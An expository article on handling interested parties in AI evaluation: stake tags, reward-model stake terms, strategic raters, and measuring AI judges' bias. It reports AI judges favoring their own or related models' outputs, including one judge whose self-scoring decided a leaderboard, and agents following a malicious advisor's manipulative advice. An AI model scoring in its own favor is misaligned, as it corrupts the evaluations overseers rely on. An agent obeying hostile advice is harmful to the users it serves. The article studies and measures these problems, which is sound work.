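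In a similar story about an insurance employee, people mentioned a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16% of their answers, while Google's Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1%. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's rate rose to between 55% and 93%. Measurements of Gemma's internal activity during the original story suggested that it detected little malice, rather than detecting it and leaving it out of the answer.

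People may be too suspicious of whistleblowers, so human answers aren't necessarily correct. But the effect of the added sentence suggests changing the hospital's tag from "employed by the maker of A" to "employed by the maker of A, which gains if A wins", so that the model doesn't have to infer why the employment matters.

### When a disclosure lowers the score of sound work

An AI reader can also react too strongly. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and varied only the statement of how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, produced 23,652 reviews. The statements describe how the authors did the work, not what they stand to gain, but like a stake tag, they give a reader a reason for doubt without changing the evidence.

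Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. When it said that AI had done everything, all six gave significantly lower ratings, by 0.2 to 4.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

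Small penalties changed decisions in a simulation where each reviewer accepted the top-rated 27.4% of papers. For the three reviewers that penalized the use of an agent, disclosing that use led to the rejection of 8% to 18% of the accepted papers, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway.

Leysen and colleagues regard these penalties as bias, because the papers were otherwise identical. But a paper doesn't reveal everything about its experiments, so it may be reasonable to trust an unsupervised AI's experiments less. How much less depends on how often such papers are wrong, and the reviewers had no figures on that.

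One reviewer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cut its rating by 4.1 points for an AI author when it gave only a rating, but by 0.5 when it first wrote a review of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Writing a review first made much less difference for most of the other reviewers. A model that reads tagged reports could similarly assess what each report contains before scoring it.

Authors who expect a penalty have a reason to understate how much they relied on AI. Sources have a similar incentive when they write their own stake tags, so the hospital would do better to identify its clinicians' employers from payroll or contract records.

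### Do warnings and rules help?

Telling models to be careful does little. Pradhan and Goley added an instruction to "think carefully and critically evaluate all sources", but the models still accepted impossible statistics. For example, one analyst reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 customer accounts, when the true margin would be about 1.7 points. All six models could usually spot this error when they reviewed the claim by itself.

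More specific instructions had mixed effects. Asking models to check that each source's statistics were consistent made most of them rely less on impossible figures, but generally reduced their reliance on valid ones by nearly as much. A checklist that named the kinds of error to look for lowered Claude Opus 4.5's index by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's by 0.22 and 0.04, but it made Qwen 32B rely more on both kinds. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall result as blanket skepticism, which seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

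A rule for weighing sources worked better in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They gave two medium-sized Qwen models an organized record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. Adding the principle increased the effect of swapping the track records by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. Both models still answered correctly whenever a trusted check settled the question. A hospital that has measured its vendor's bias could go further and give the model the corrected figure, so the model wouldn't have to weigh the evidence itself.

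The most realistic tests involve agents that act on advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best offer among real listings and scams, and choose a safe fix for faulty code. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which newer versions have since replaced. The six models solved about 71% of the tasks without advice. Suggestions from a helpful AI advisor raised this to 91%, and suggestions from a malicious one lowered it by 41 points. A malicious advisor is worse than most interested parties, so the 41-point drop can't be used to estimate the effect of an ordinary vendor's advice.

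The agents could usually tell good suggestions from bad ones. When asked to rate the value of the suggested action from −1 to 1, they gave an average of 0.54 with the helpful advisor and −0.47 with the malicious one. But when they weren't asked for a rating, they often followed the malicious advisor's bad suggestions.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they warned the agent that the advice might be manipulative and told it to follow the advice only if it seemed correct. The second was a "vigilance harness", a program that prompts the model separately for three things: what the advisor is suggesting, how valuable that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. The model answers the last two without seeing the advisor's message. The harness then updates λ, an estimate of the advisor's benevolence, and follows the advice only if λ exceeds the agent's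 usual success rate.

| Change from working alone, in percentage points | Malicious advisor | Helpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −41 | +20 |
| Warning | −23 | +4 |
| Harness | −4 | +3 |

The harness removed most of the harm and most of the benefit, so using it was close to excluding the advisor. This follows from its formula, which starts λ at 0.5 and raises it to 0.5 + *v*²/4 after a first suggestion that the model values at *v*. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone therefore switches to the suggestion only when *v* is at least 0.89, and so rejects much good advice.

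Robinson and colleagues started every advisor at the same λ, but a stake tag could help set a better starting value. Starting a disinterested advisor at 0.8 would let the agent accept moderately good suggestions immediately. But the agent would also accept a first suggestion it valued at −0.5, because λ would fall only to 0.74.

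## How can a reward model learn from raters whose stakes are known?

Neither people nor AI models reliably discount a tagged report by the right amount. A developer training a reward model can instead build the discount into the training formula. Doing so requires a stake tag on each comparison and some comparisons by raters who have no stake.

### What pooling does to the scores

The Bradley-Terry formula is easiest to work with in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 55% about 0.20 and 75% about 1.10. In the formula, a rater's log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between the answers' scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that choices reveal only these differences and that the standard version assumes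 every rater chooses in the same way.

Suppose clinicians employed by the maker of A chose A 75% of the time on the hospital's shared batch of documents, and independent clinicians chose it 55% of the time, the same 20-point gap as before. If a developer pools equal numbers of both without tags, A wins 65% of the comparisons and gets a score lead of 0.62. The independent clinicians alone would have given it a lead of 0.20, so about two thirds of the pooled lead is bias.

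The last step of RLHF magnifies the error. It usually rewards the language model for high scores and penalizes it for straying from its original behavior. The ideal solution multiplies the model's original odds of writing one answer rather than another by e^(*d*/τ), where *d* is the score difference and τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ = 0.1 and the model starts out writing A-style and B-style documents equally often, a 0.20 lead for A reduces B-style documents to about one in eight, and a 0.62 lead reduces them to about one in 500.

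### Models of individual raters

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each observer makes each kind of error when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a rough guess at the answers based on what most observers reported, uses that guess to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The method can reveal that one observer says "yes" too readily. But if most observers share a bias, it will treat their biased answers as correct.

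Many later models, which Liu, Shi and Sun review, multiply the score difference by a number representing each rater's reliability. A rater whose number is near zero chooses almost at random, while one with a large number nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. Some versions let this number vary with the topic or the rater's background.

Estimating a rater's reliability is a poor substitute for knowing the rater's stake. When two documents are equally good, a model that uses only reliability predicts a 50% split, but the maker's clinicians would still favor A. Given only the hospital's shared batch, the model would estimate that the maker's clinicians are more than five times as reliable as the independent ones, because 1.10 is more than five times 0.20. Some systems also use estimated reliability to choose the next rater, so they would send these clinicians more work.

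Screening raters for consistency has the same weakness, because a rater who favors her employer every time is perfectly consistent and would pass. Such screening can still change the results considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

A different kind of model allows for how people use a rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give most answers 80 and another may give them 50, though both rank the answers identically. The method of Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, begins with one reward model trained on everybody's preferences. For each rater, it fits a straight line that converts the model's scores into her ratings, which gives her a slope and an offset. It then estimates how much raters truly differ, by taking the variance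 of the fitted values and subtracting what sampling error would produce. Finally it moves each rater's values toward the average, giving her own data the weight

ω = *T* / (*T* + *V*),

where *T* is the true variance between raters and *V* is the sampling variance of her own estimate. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

Suppose a rater's first few ratings suggest an offset 12 points above average. If *T* is 100 and *V* is 300, ω is 0.25 and the method assigns her only 3 of the 12 points. Once she has rated enough answers to bring *V* down to 25, ω is 0.8 and the method assigns her 9.6 of the 12 points.

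Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset. It cut the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%, and most of the gain came from the offsets. Fitting each person separately, without shrinkage, gave an error of 23.7. The method needed about five ratings per person to predict better than a single line fitted to everyone. Demographic data could not replace rater identities. Of six characteristics, only gender had a detectable link to the fitted values, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. Predictions got worse for 28% of raters. Shrinkage moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest toward the average, which can erase an unusual but genuine view.

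None of this changes which answer the reward model prefers. It picked the preferred answer in a pair 68.34% of the time both with and without shrinkage, because stretching and shifting one person's scores almost never changes their order. An offset adds the same number of points to every answer, so it can represent a rater who is generous to all answers but not one who is generous only to her employer's product.

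### Groups, hidden context and missing identities

Some developers sort raters into groups and train a reward model for each. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026), a preliminary study, divided 21 raters of text summaries into two groups. The groups' models identified the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model, all close to guessing.

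An untagged stake is an example of what researchers call *hidden context*, a factor that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooling choices under hidden context acts like a Borda count, a voting system in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Borda counts encourage tactical voting. For example, a clinician who wants document A to win can rank document B below a third document she knows is worse, which takes a point away from B.

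Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to learn from raters they can't tell apart. Their method turns each example of behavior into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected example's list from the chosen one's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to get a few main directions of preference. When a new user answers some comparisons, the method weights each direction by how well it predicts her answers.

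They tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks, not on language models. In a simulated kitchen with four possible goals, it predicted users' choices 78% of the time with rater identities and 72% without them, compared with 55% for a single reward model. Identities made a much larger difference to the robots trained on these predictions, which completed 66% of their tasks when the method had used identities and 5% when it hadn't.

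A developer can't tell from the choices whether a direction reflects taste or a stake, but could have a few disinterested people play the part of the new user and then score outputs with their weights.

### Adding a stake term

A term for what the rater gains takes one more symbol:

log-odds of choosing *y* over *y′* = r(*y*) − r(*y′*) + β × (g(*y*) − g(*y′*)).

Here g(*y*) is 1 if the rater gains when *y* wins and 0 otherwise, and β measures how much such a gain shifts her choices. If she gains only from *y*, her log-odds of choosing it rise by β. If she gains from both outputs or from neither, the β term is zero. The developer estimates β together with the scores during training and sets β to zero when using the reward model.

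| Clinicians on the shared batch | Chose A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Employed by A's maker | 75% | 1.10 |
| Independent | 55% | 0.20 |
| Equal numbers of both, untagged | 65% | 0.62 |
| Employed by A's maker, after subtracting β | 55% | 0.20 |

The estimate of β is 1.10 − 0.20 = 0.90. On this batch, the correction only reproduces the independent clinicians' answer, so the maker's clinicians contribute only a measurement of their own bias. Their judgments become useful on the medication notes, which no independent clinician judged. The maker's clinicians chose A 80% of the time on those notes, a log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 0.90 leaves 0.49, which corresponds to choosing A 62% of the time.

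Subtracting 20 points gave 60%, which is nearly the same, but the two methods differ more toward the ends of the scale. If the maker's clinicians had chosen A only 15% of the time, subtraction would put A's true rate at −5%, while the stake term would give 7%.

Both figures are imprecise. If each group had judged 200 documents in the shared batch, β would have a margin of error of about 0.42. Combined with the small sample of 40 medication notes, that means the corrected rate of 62% could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, even if the bias carries over perfectly.

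The stake term also changes how far each choice moves the reward model's scores, because in training a choice moves them in proportion to how improbable it was under the current estimates. Once the estimates have settled, a choice by a clinician from A's maker has a weight of 0.25 if it is for A and 0.75 if it is for B. An independent clinician's choice of B has a weight of 0.55. A vote against the rater's own interest therefore counts for more than the same vote from someone with no interest, as it did for the rational listener who heard a salesman advise against buying.

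Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested a closely related term, which measures how much each rater leans toward any attribute of an answer that the developer names, such as length. They added it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model, and they note that it would also work in a reward model.

In one experiment, every answer ended with a signature, and 60 simulated raters tended to favor certain kinds of name. The models signed with women's names about half the time before training and at least 96% of the time after standard DPO. With the bias term, the share stayed between 49% and 55%. The estimates of each rater's bias correlated at 0.95 or higher with the biases the researchers had planted. This was an easy test, because the simulated raters chose answers by the same formula that the method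 assumes.

With 227 real raters and length as the attribute, the term removed about half of the extra length that DPO produced. Removing all of it might not be right, since a longer answer is sometimes better. A bias the developer hadn't named stayed in the model.

The signature experiment also shows why recording each rater's group is more useful than inferring it. The 60 raters belonged to three classes of 20, but a competing method that inferred their types from their choices put 54 to 58 of them into a single type.

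### When quality and bias can't be separated

Suppose every rater works for A's maker, and they choose A 75% of the time. A score lead of 1.10 with no bias fits these choices exactly. A lead of 0.20 with a β of 0.90 fits them equally well, and so does a lead of −0.50, which would make A the worse product, with a β of 1.60. More comparisons from the same raters would not help distinguish between these three explanations.

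Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the raters have enough comparisons in common, their choices determine how biased each rater is relative to the others. But the developer can add a constant to the score of every output with the favored attribute and subtract the same constant from every rater's bias without changing any predicted choice. For example, the choices might show that one clinician favors A by 0.5 more than her colleague does, but not whether the colleague favors A at all.

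In experiments by Ferrara and colleagues, training started from the original model with every bias at zero, and most of the shared leaning ended up in the bias term rather than in the trained model. The data also allowed other splits. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of baseline a normative decision, which is reasonable for length or style. But when raters have a stake, the correct baseline is a matter of fact, because it is what they would have chosen without the stake. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased could settle the baseline, and a developer can use stake tags to look for such raters.

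Clinicians with no stake can still be biased, though. Setting β to zero for the independent clinicians assumes that the two groups would have judged alike if neither had a stake. If the maker's clinicians prefer A partly because they understand medication notes better, β includes the effect of that expertise, and the correction removes it. A better design would hide which product wrote each document in a random half of the comparisons. The developer could then compare the maker's clinicians' judgments with and without that information, unless the clinicians recognize their own product's style.

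*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that predict both an average score for each answer and how widely opinions of it vary. Choices alone also leave the scale of these predictions undetermined, because doubling every score and every spread changes no predicted choice. The paper solves this by adding two labels to some answers, one for whether the answer passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. These labels come from other reward models or AI judges, so this solution could bring in a new interested party.

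*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) shows that a simplified version of the architecture behind language models can't always infer an unfamiliar rater's preferences from her choices, however many choices it is given. Adding her response times solves this, because they indicate how strong her preferences are. Response times wouldn't replace a tag stating the rater's stake, since a quick choice may also come from a rater who decided beforehand to favor her employer.

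### What developers would have to record

Most published methods model raters' taste or reliability, partly because both can be inferred from the raters' choices. An unreliable rater contradicts herself, and people with similar tastes agree with each other. Information about a rater's stake has to come from outside those choices, and few datasets have a field for it. Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref, the source of their 227 real raters, as one of the few public collections that identify raters at all.

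In much recent work, researchers also have a different aim. They are trying to serve people whose tastes differ, so they keep whatever is particular to each rater. A personalized reward model trained on ratings from A's maker's clinicians would learn to favor answers that please the maker.

To estimate a stake term, a developer would have to record who made each output, which result the rater gains from, and how the rater knows this. It would also have to assign comparisons to raters at random, with some going to both interested and disinterested raters.

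These records show where people work and who pays them. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both rater identifiers and estimates of individual bias as personal data. Wrong estimates can also do harm. For a rater with 20 relevant comparisons, the margin of error is about 1.0, more than the 0.90 that the developer is trying to detect. A platform that dismissed raters based on these estimates would dismiss many of them by chance.

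Using a single β for each kind of stake avoids much of this, because the developer needs only a category for each comparison, not a name. In the signature experiment, one shared bias term for each attribute produced almost exactly the same trained model as 60 individual terms. A category can still identify someone if only three clinicians from A's maker took part. If a developer needs individual estimates, it can use Raj's weighting, but it should shrink each estimate toward the average for raters with the same stake. Shrinking toward the average of all raters would make interested raters look less biased than they are and disinterested raters look more biased than they are.

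### Raters who adapt

A fixed β describes raters who don't react to the correction. Suppose one of the maker's clinicians knows about the correction and exaggerates her preference for A. If she does this in every comparison, her bias shows up in the shared ones and the estimated β rises to match. But if she can tell which comparisons are shared, she can judge those honestly and favor A in the rest. The developer will then estimate a β of zero and accept her 75% at face value. The shared comparisons therefore have to look like all the others. Choosing A every time doesn't help her, because her estimated bias then grows without limit and those choices stop affecting the scores.

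Raters can also manipulate a system that has no stake term. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues assume that each rater wants the trained model to suit her own goals and that the developer wants to maximize the average benefit to all raters. In their two-rater example, with labels added here for clarity, one rater values only accuracy and the other only brevity. The model can write in a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on both, or in a thorough style, which scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity.

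If both raters are honest, the developer picks the balanced style, which has a total benefit of 1, against 0.75 for the thorough one. Suppose the first rater instead pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes accuracy. This cancels the second rater's preference, so the developer picks the thorough style. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

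Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to misreport, but it can greatly reduce the average benefit to raters. With *k* raters, the average benefit under any such method falls short of the best possible by at least (*k* − 1)/*k* in the worst case, on a scale where the best is worth about 1. More data doesn't reduce this loss, and more raters increase it. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which leaves two kinds of strategyproof rule: one voter always decides, or the outcome is always one of the same two options. Suppose one rater out of ten decides. She values one answer at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other nine value them at 0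 and 1. She honestly picks her favorite, so the average benefit is 0.1, when the other answer would have given almost 1.

This bound assumes that the developer's goals include every rater's goals, so it applies to raters who are entitled to a say, not to those who only report facts. On a question of fact, letting one competent, disinterested clinician decide is strategyproof and may also be accurate.

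Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a partial solution, the *pessimistic median*. Their method uses each rater's choices to estimate a range for the weight she puts on each feature of an answer. It takes the median weight across raters for each feature, then selects the model that does best under the least favorable values within the ranges. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on brevity, and the last one claims 500 instead, the mean rises from 3 to 102 but the median stays at 3.

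Three assumptions limit the result. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features. The model must be able to combine the features freely within their limits, although in practice they often constrain each other, as when more detail means less brevity. And every rater must have judged a wide enough range of answers to determine her weights. Under these conditions, quadrupling a rater's comparisons roughly halves the most she can gain by misreporting. Adding raters brings the median closer to the average but also compounds the errors in their estimated weights. To double the number of raters without making that part of the guarantee worse, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each.

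Using the median rating protects against interested raters only if they are a minority. If six of ten raters work for A's maker, the median rater works there too, so the developer would still need the tags.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule when raters can change only which answer they pick, not how consistently they pick it. This suggests that asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer gives an interested party more room to exaggerate. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and offers a method that limits how much anyone can gain by misreporting.

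### Paying raters to be honest

A developer can also try to encourage honesty with payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two main families of payment scheme. One uses VCG payments, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, which charge each participant for the loss that her report causes the others. In the example with two raters, the one who values accuracy pays nothing if she is honest, because the other rater alone would also have chosen the balanced style. If she lies, she causes him a loss of 0.5 and has to pay that amount, so she ends up with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 she would get by being honest.

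However, VCG payments treat every gain as legitimate. A vendor with enough at stake could pay the charge and get the result it wants. That may be acceptable when raters are judging taste, but not when they are judging a product's safety. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real applications.

Methods in the other family pay raters by comparing their answers. Under *output agreement*, raters earn more when their answers match, so they do better choosing A if most of the others favor it. A *Bayesian truth serum* asks each rater to answer and to forecast the others' answers, then rewards answers that are more common than forecast. If raters forecast that 20% will choose B and 30% do, those who chose B earn a bonus. Raters who honestly hold a minority view can therefore earn well, which is difficult under output agreement.

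Under both schemes, the reward for honesty has to exceed what the rater stands to gain by lying. If honesty earns her $2 on average and her employer will pay her $10 for a favorable answer, she does better by lying, just as the vaccine maker did when its outside profit exceeded its losses in the market. These payments are better suited to raters who are careless or who guess at what the client wants than to raters with a large stake in the result. They also do little for unpaid users, whose feedback *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes to filter and weight by its estimated quality.

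Hao and Duan's method, as summarized by Kleine Buening and colleagues, rewards accurate raters with influence. It identifies over time which rater is most accurate and adjusts everyone's weight accordingly. Influence matters most to people who care about the outcome, so it is a better incentive for interested parties than a small bonus. But a vendor's clinicians could gain influence by rating appointment letters honestly and then use it to skew the results for medication notes, so the developer would have to measure accuracy separately for each kind of document.

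## Can an AI judge's favoritism be measured and corrected?

Estimating a stake term requires different raters to judge the same comparisons. Collecting these judgments from clinicians is expensive, but AI judges can provide them cheaply because every judge can score every answer.

A judge shows *self-preference* if it favors its own outputs more than their quality warrants, and *family preference* if it does the same for outputs of related models. Either bias is hard to measure because strong models write good answers, and an accurate judge will rate good answers highly even when it or a related model wrote them.

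### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Questions with checkable answers can separate bias from a justified preference for the better answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On math problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in these cases, it was right 97% of the time. A measure based only on how often it chose its own answer would have counted all of those choices as bias. But when its own answer was wrong, which was less common, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

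Even the 86% may overstate the favoritism, since a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to grade answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On factual questions, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 36% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers almost the same chance. Llama 3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance, 23 points more than it gave the others. Across 37,448 comparisons, mostly with models that are now old, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

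### Comparing judges on the same candidate

Most answers that AI judges score have no answer key. Awuni and colleagues measured judges' preference for their own model family without one, by having judges from different families score the same answers. Models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared all six pairings of the answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own writing, so any favoritism was toward another model in its family. An answer earned one point for winning a pairing in both orders, and each answer earned half a point if the winner changed with the order.

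The average support that judge *j* gives candidate *c* can be written as

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *a*(*j*) + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*).

*a* is the judge's general generosity, *b* is the four judges' average view of the candidate's quality, and *g* is the extra support this judge gives this candidate. Every comparison awards exactly one point, so no judge can be generous overall and *a* is zero. The values of *b* sum to zero across the four candidates, and the values of *g* sum to zero across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate.

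The obvious way to look for favoritism is to compare candidates within one judge, for example by asking whether the Qwen judge gives Qwen more support than it gives the other three. For a family *f*, the other three candidates' values of *b* and *g* must add up to −*b*(*f*) and −*g*(*f*, *f*), so their averages are a third of that. The difference is therefore

4/3 × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)],

which still contains the candidate's quality. The better way is to compare judges on one candidate, asking whether Qwen's answers get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges. Now *b*(*f*) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

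4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*).

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Comparing candidates | Comparing judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

Qwen and Yi both have a lift of 0.076 by the second method. The first method makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's the weakest. This added 0.084 to Qwen's figure and took 0.080 off Yi's. The average lift for the four families is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.084.

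When judges give scores instead of choosing winners, some are stricter than others and *a* no longer disappears. The developers of *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had this problem on a real leaderboard. Nine models carried out 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI agent, and three judges scored the results out of 10. Two of the judges were also contestants. For each of those two, Brueckner and colleagues calculated

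(its score for itself − its average for the others) − (the same gap in the other judges' scores).

Subtracting within each bracket removes the effect of the judge's strictness, and subtracting one bracket from the other removes the effect of answer quality. Grok 4.5 favored itself by 0.11 points. GPT-5.6 Sol favored itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall, but only because of the scores it gave as a judge. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave Claude Opus 5 averages of 8.15 and 8.29 and ranked it first.

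### Whether the extra support is deserved

Comparing judges controls for quality only as the judges rate it on average. The Qwen judge might still favor Qwen's answers for real merits that the other three judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to the judges' verdicts. If the judges were rewarding real merit in answers from their own model family, adjusting for the human verdict should have reduced the family effect. Instead, the effect rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. However, the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their verdicts are too noisy to rule out smaller differences in merit.

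A more likely explanation is that judges favor familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. The judges gave a typical token in a relative's answer a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Adjusting for this familiarity cut the family effect by 61%. Familiarity still may not have caused the preference, because whatever makes a relative's text predictable might also make the judge prefer it for another reason.

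Hiding which model wrote each answer won't help much if judges respond to the text itself, and results from recent models support this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each. With names hidden, judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answers. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names reduced the average by 0.09.

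As in the four-family experiment, measuring a judge's bias toward its own answers requires comparing its rankings with those of other judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also ranked them highly, placing them second on average. Opus 5 placed them 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did, which is close to the largest gap possible, so the rankings can't show how strong its self-preference is. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competition, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

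Telling a judge which work is its own can bias its scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. But labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A developer who records authorship to correct a judge's scores should therefore keep that record out of the judge's prompt.

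### Measuring against a reference score

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured quality with a separate reference score. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. The same nine models then scored the answers as judges. A regression, which finds the values that best fit the data, split each judge's score into parts:

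score = strictness + *k* × (human score) + *s* (if the answer is the judge's own) + *f* (if it is a relative's) + noise.

The value of *k* shows how closely the judge follows human opinion. Suppose *k* is 0.8, *s* is 0.25 and strictness is zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge will score another model's answer at 0.40 and its own at 0.65.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and judges from OpenAI and Anthropic also favored other models from their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were above 0.90, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, which was similar to the size of their self-preference.

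The two methods depend on different assumptions. Awuni and colleagues need every judge to compare every pair and assume that the other judges are right about quality on average. Spiliopoulou and colleagues can work with an incomplete set of judges but need the reference scores, and they assume that the people who gave those scores are unbiased and share the judge's general tastes. If a judge writes long answers and likes them more than people do, the regression may count that taste as self-preference, although adjusting for length barely changed Spiliopoulou and colleagues' estimates. If the human scores contain errors, the regression adjusts for only part of the difference in quality, so a model that writes better answers can look biased toward itself.

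Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tried a version without human ratings. They took one model family out of the study and used its judges' average scores as the reference. The main results held, but this version, like the four-family method, relies on AI judges to measure quality.

### Relatives with a different name

Dropping judges from a candidate's family, or correcting for family preference, requires knowing which models are related, and names don't always reveal this. Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new one picks up some of the older one's tendencies. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor their own "students". They trained copies of the same small model on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had these "teachers" judge pairs of students.

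With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the teachers, a student's win rate under its own teacher was 23.6% above the average of the two judges. If that average was 50%, the student won about 62% of the time with its own teacher judging and 38% with the other. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, the effect was close to zero. It shrank as the judge and the writer of the training data became less closely related:

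| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Excess win rate |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and no share was clearly safe. The judges identified their students' writing no better than chance, so asking a judge whether it recognizes a related model's writing won't reveal the connection. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the excess from 17.5% to 9.0% with GPT and Gemini judges, which is more direct evidence that familiar writing sways judges. A useful stake tag for an AI judge would therefore have to record which models' outputs each candidate was trained on, but most developers don't disclose this.

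Models can also resemble each other without any such link. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures similarity by shared mistakes. In its simplest form, the measure is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gave to every option.

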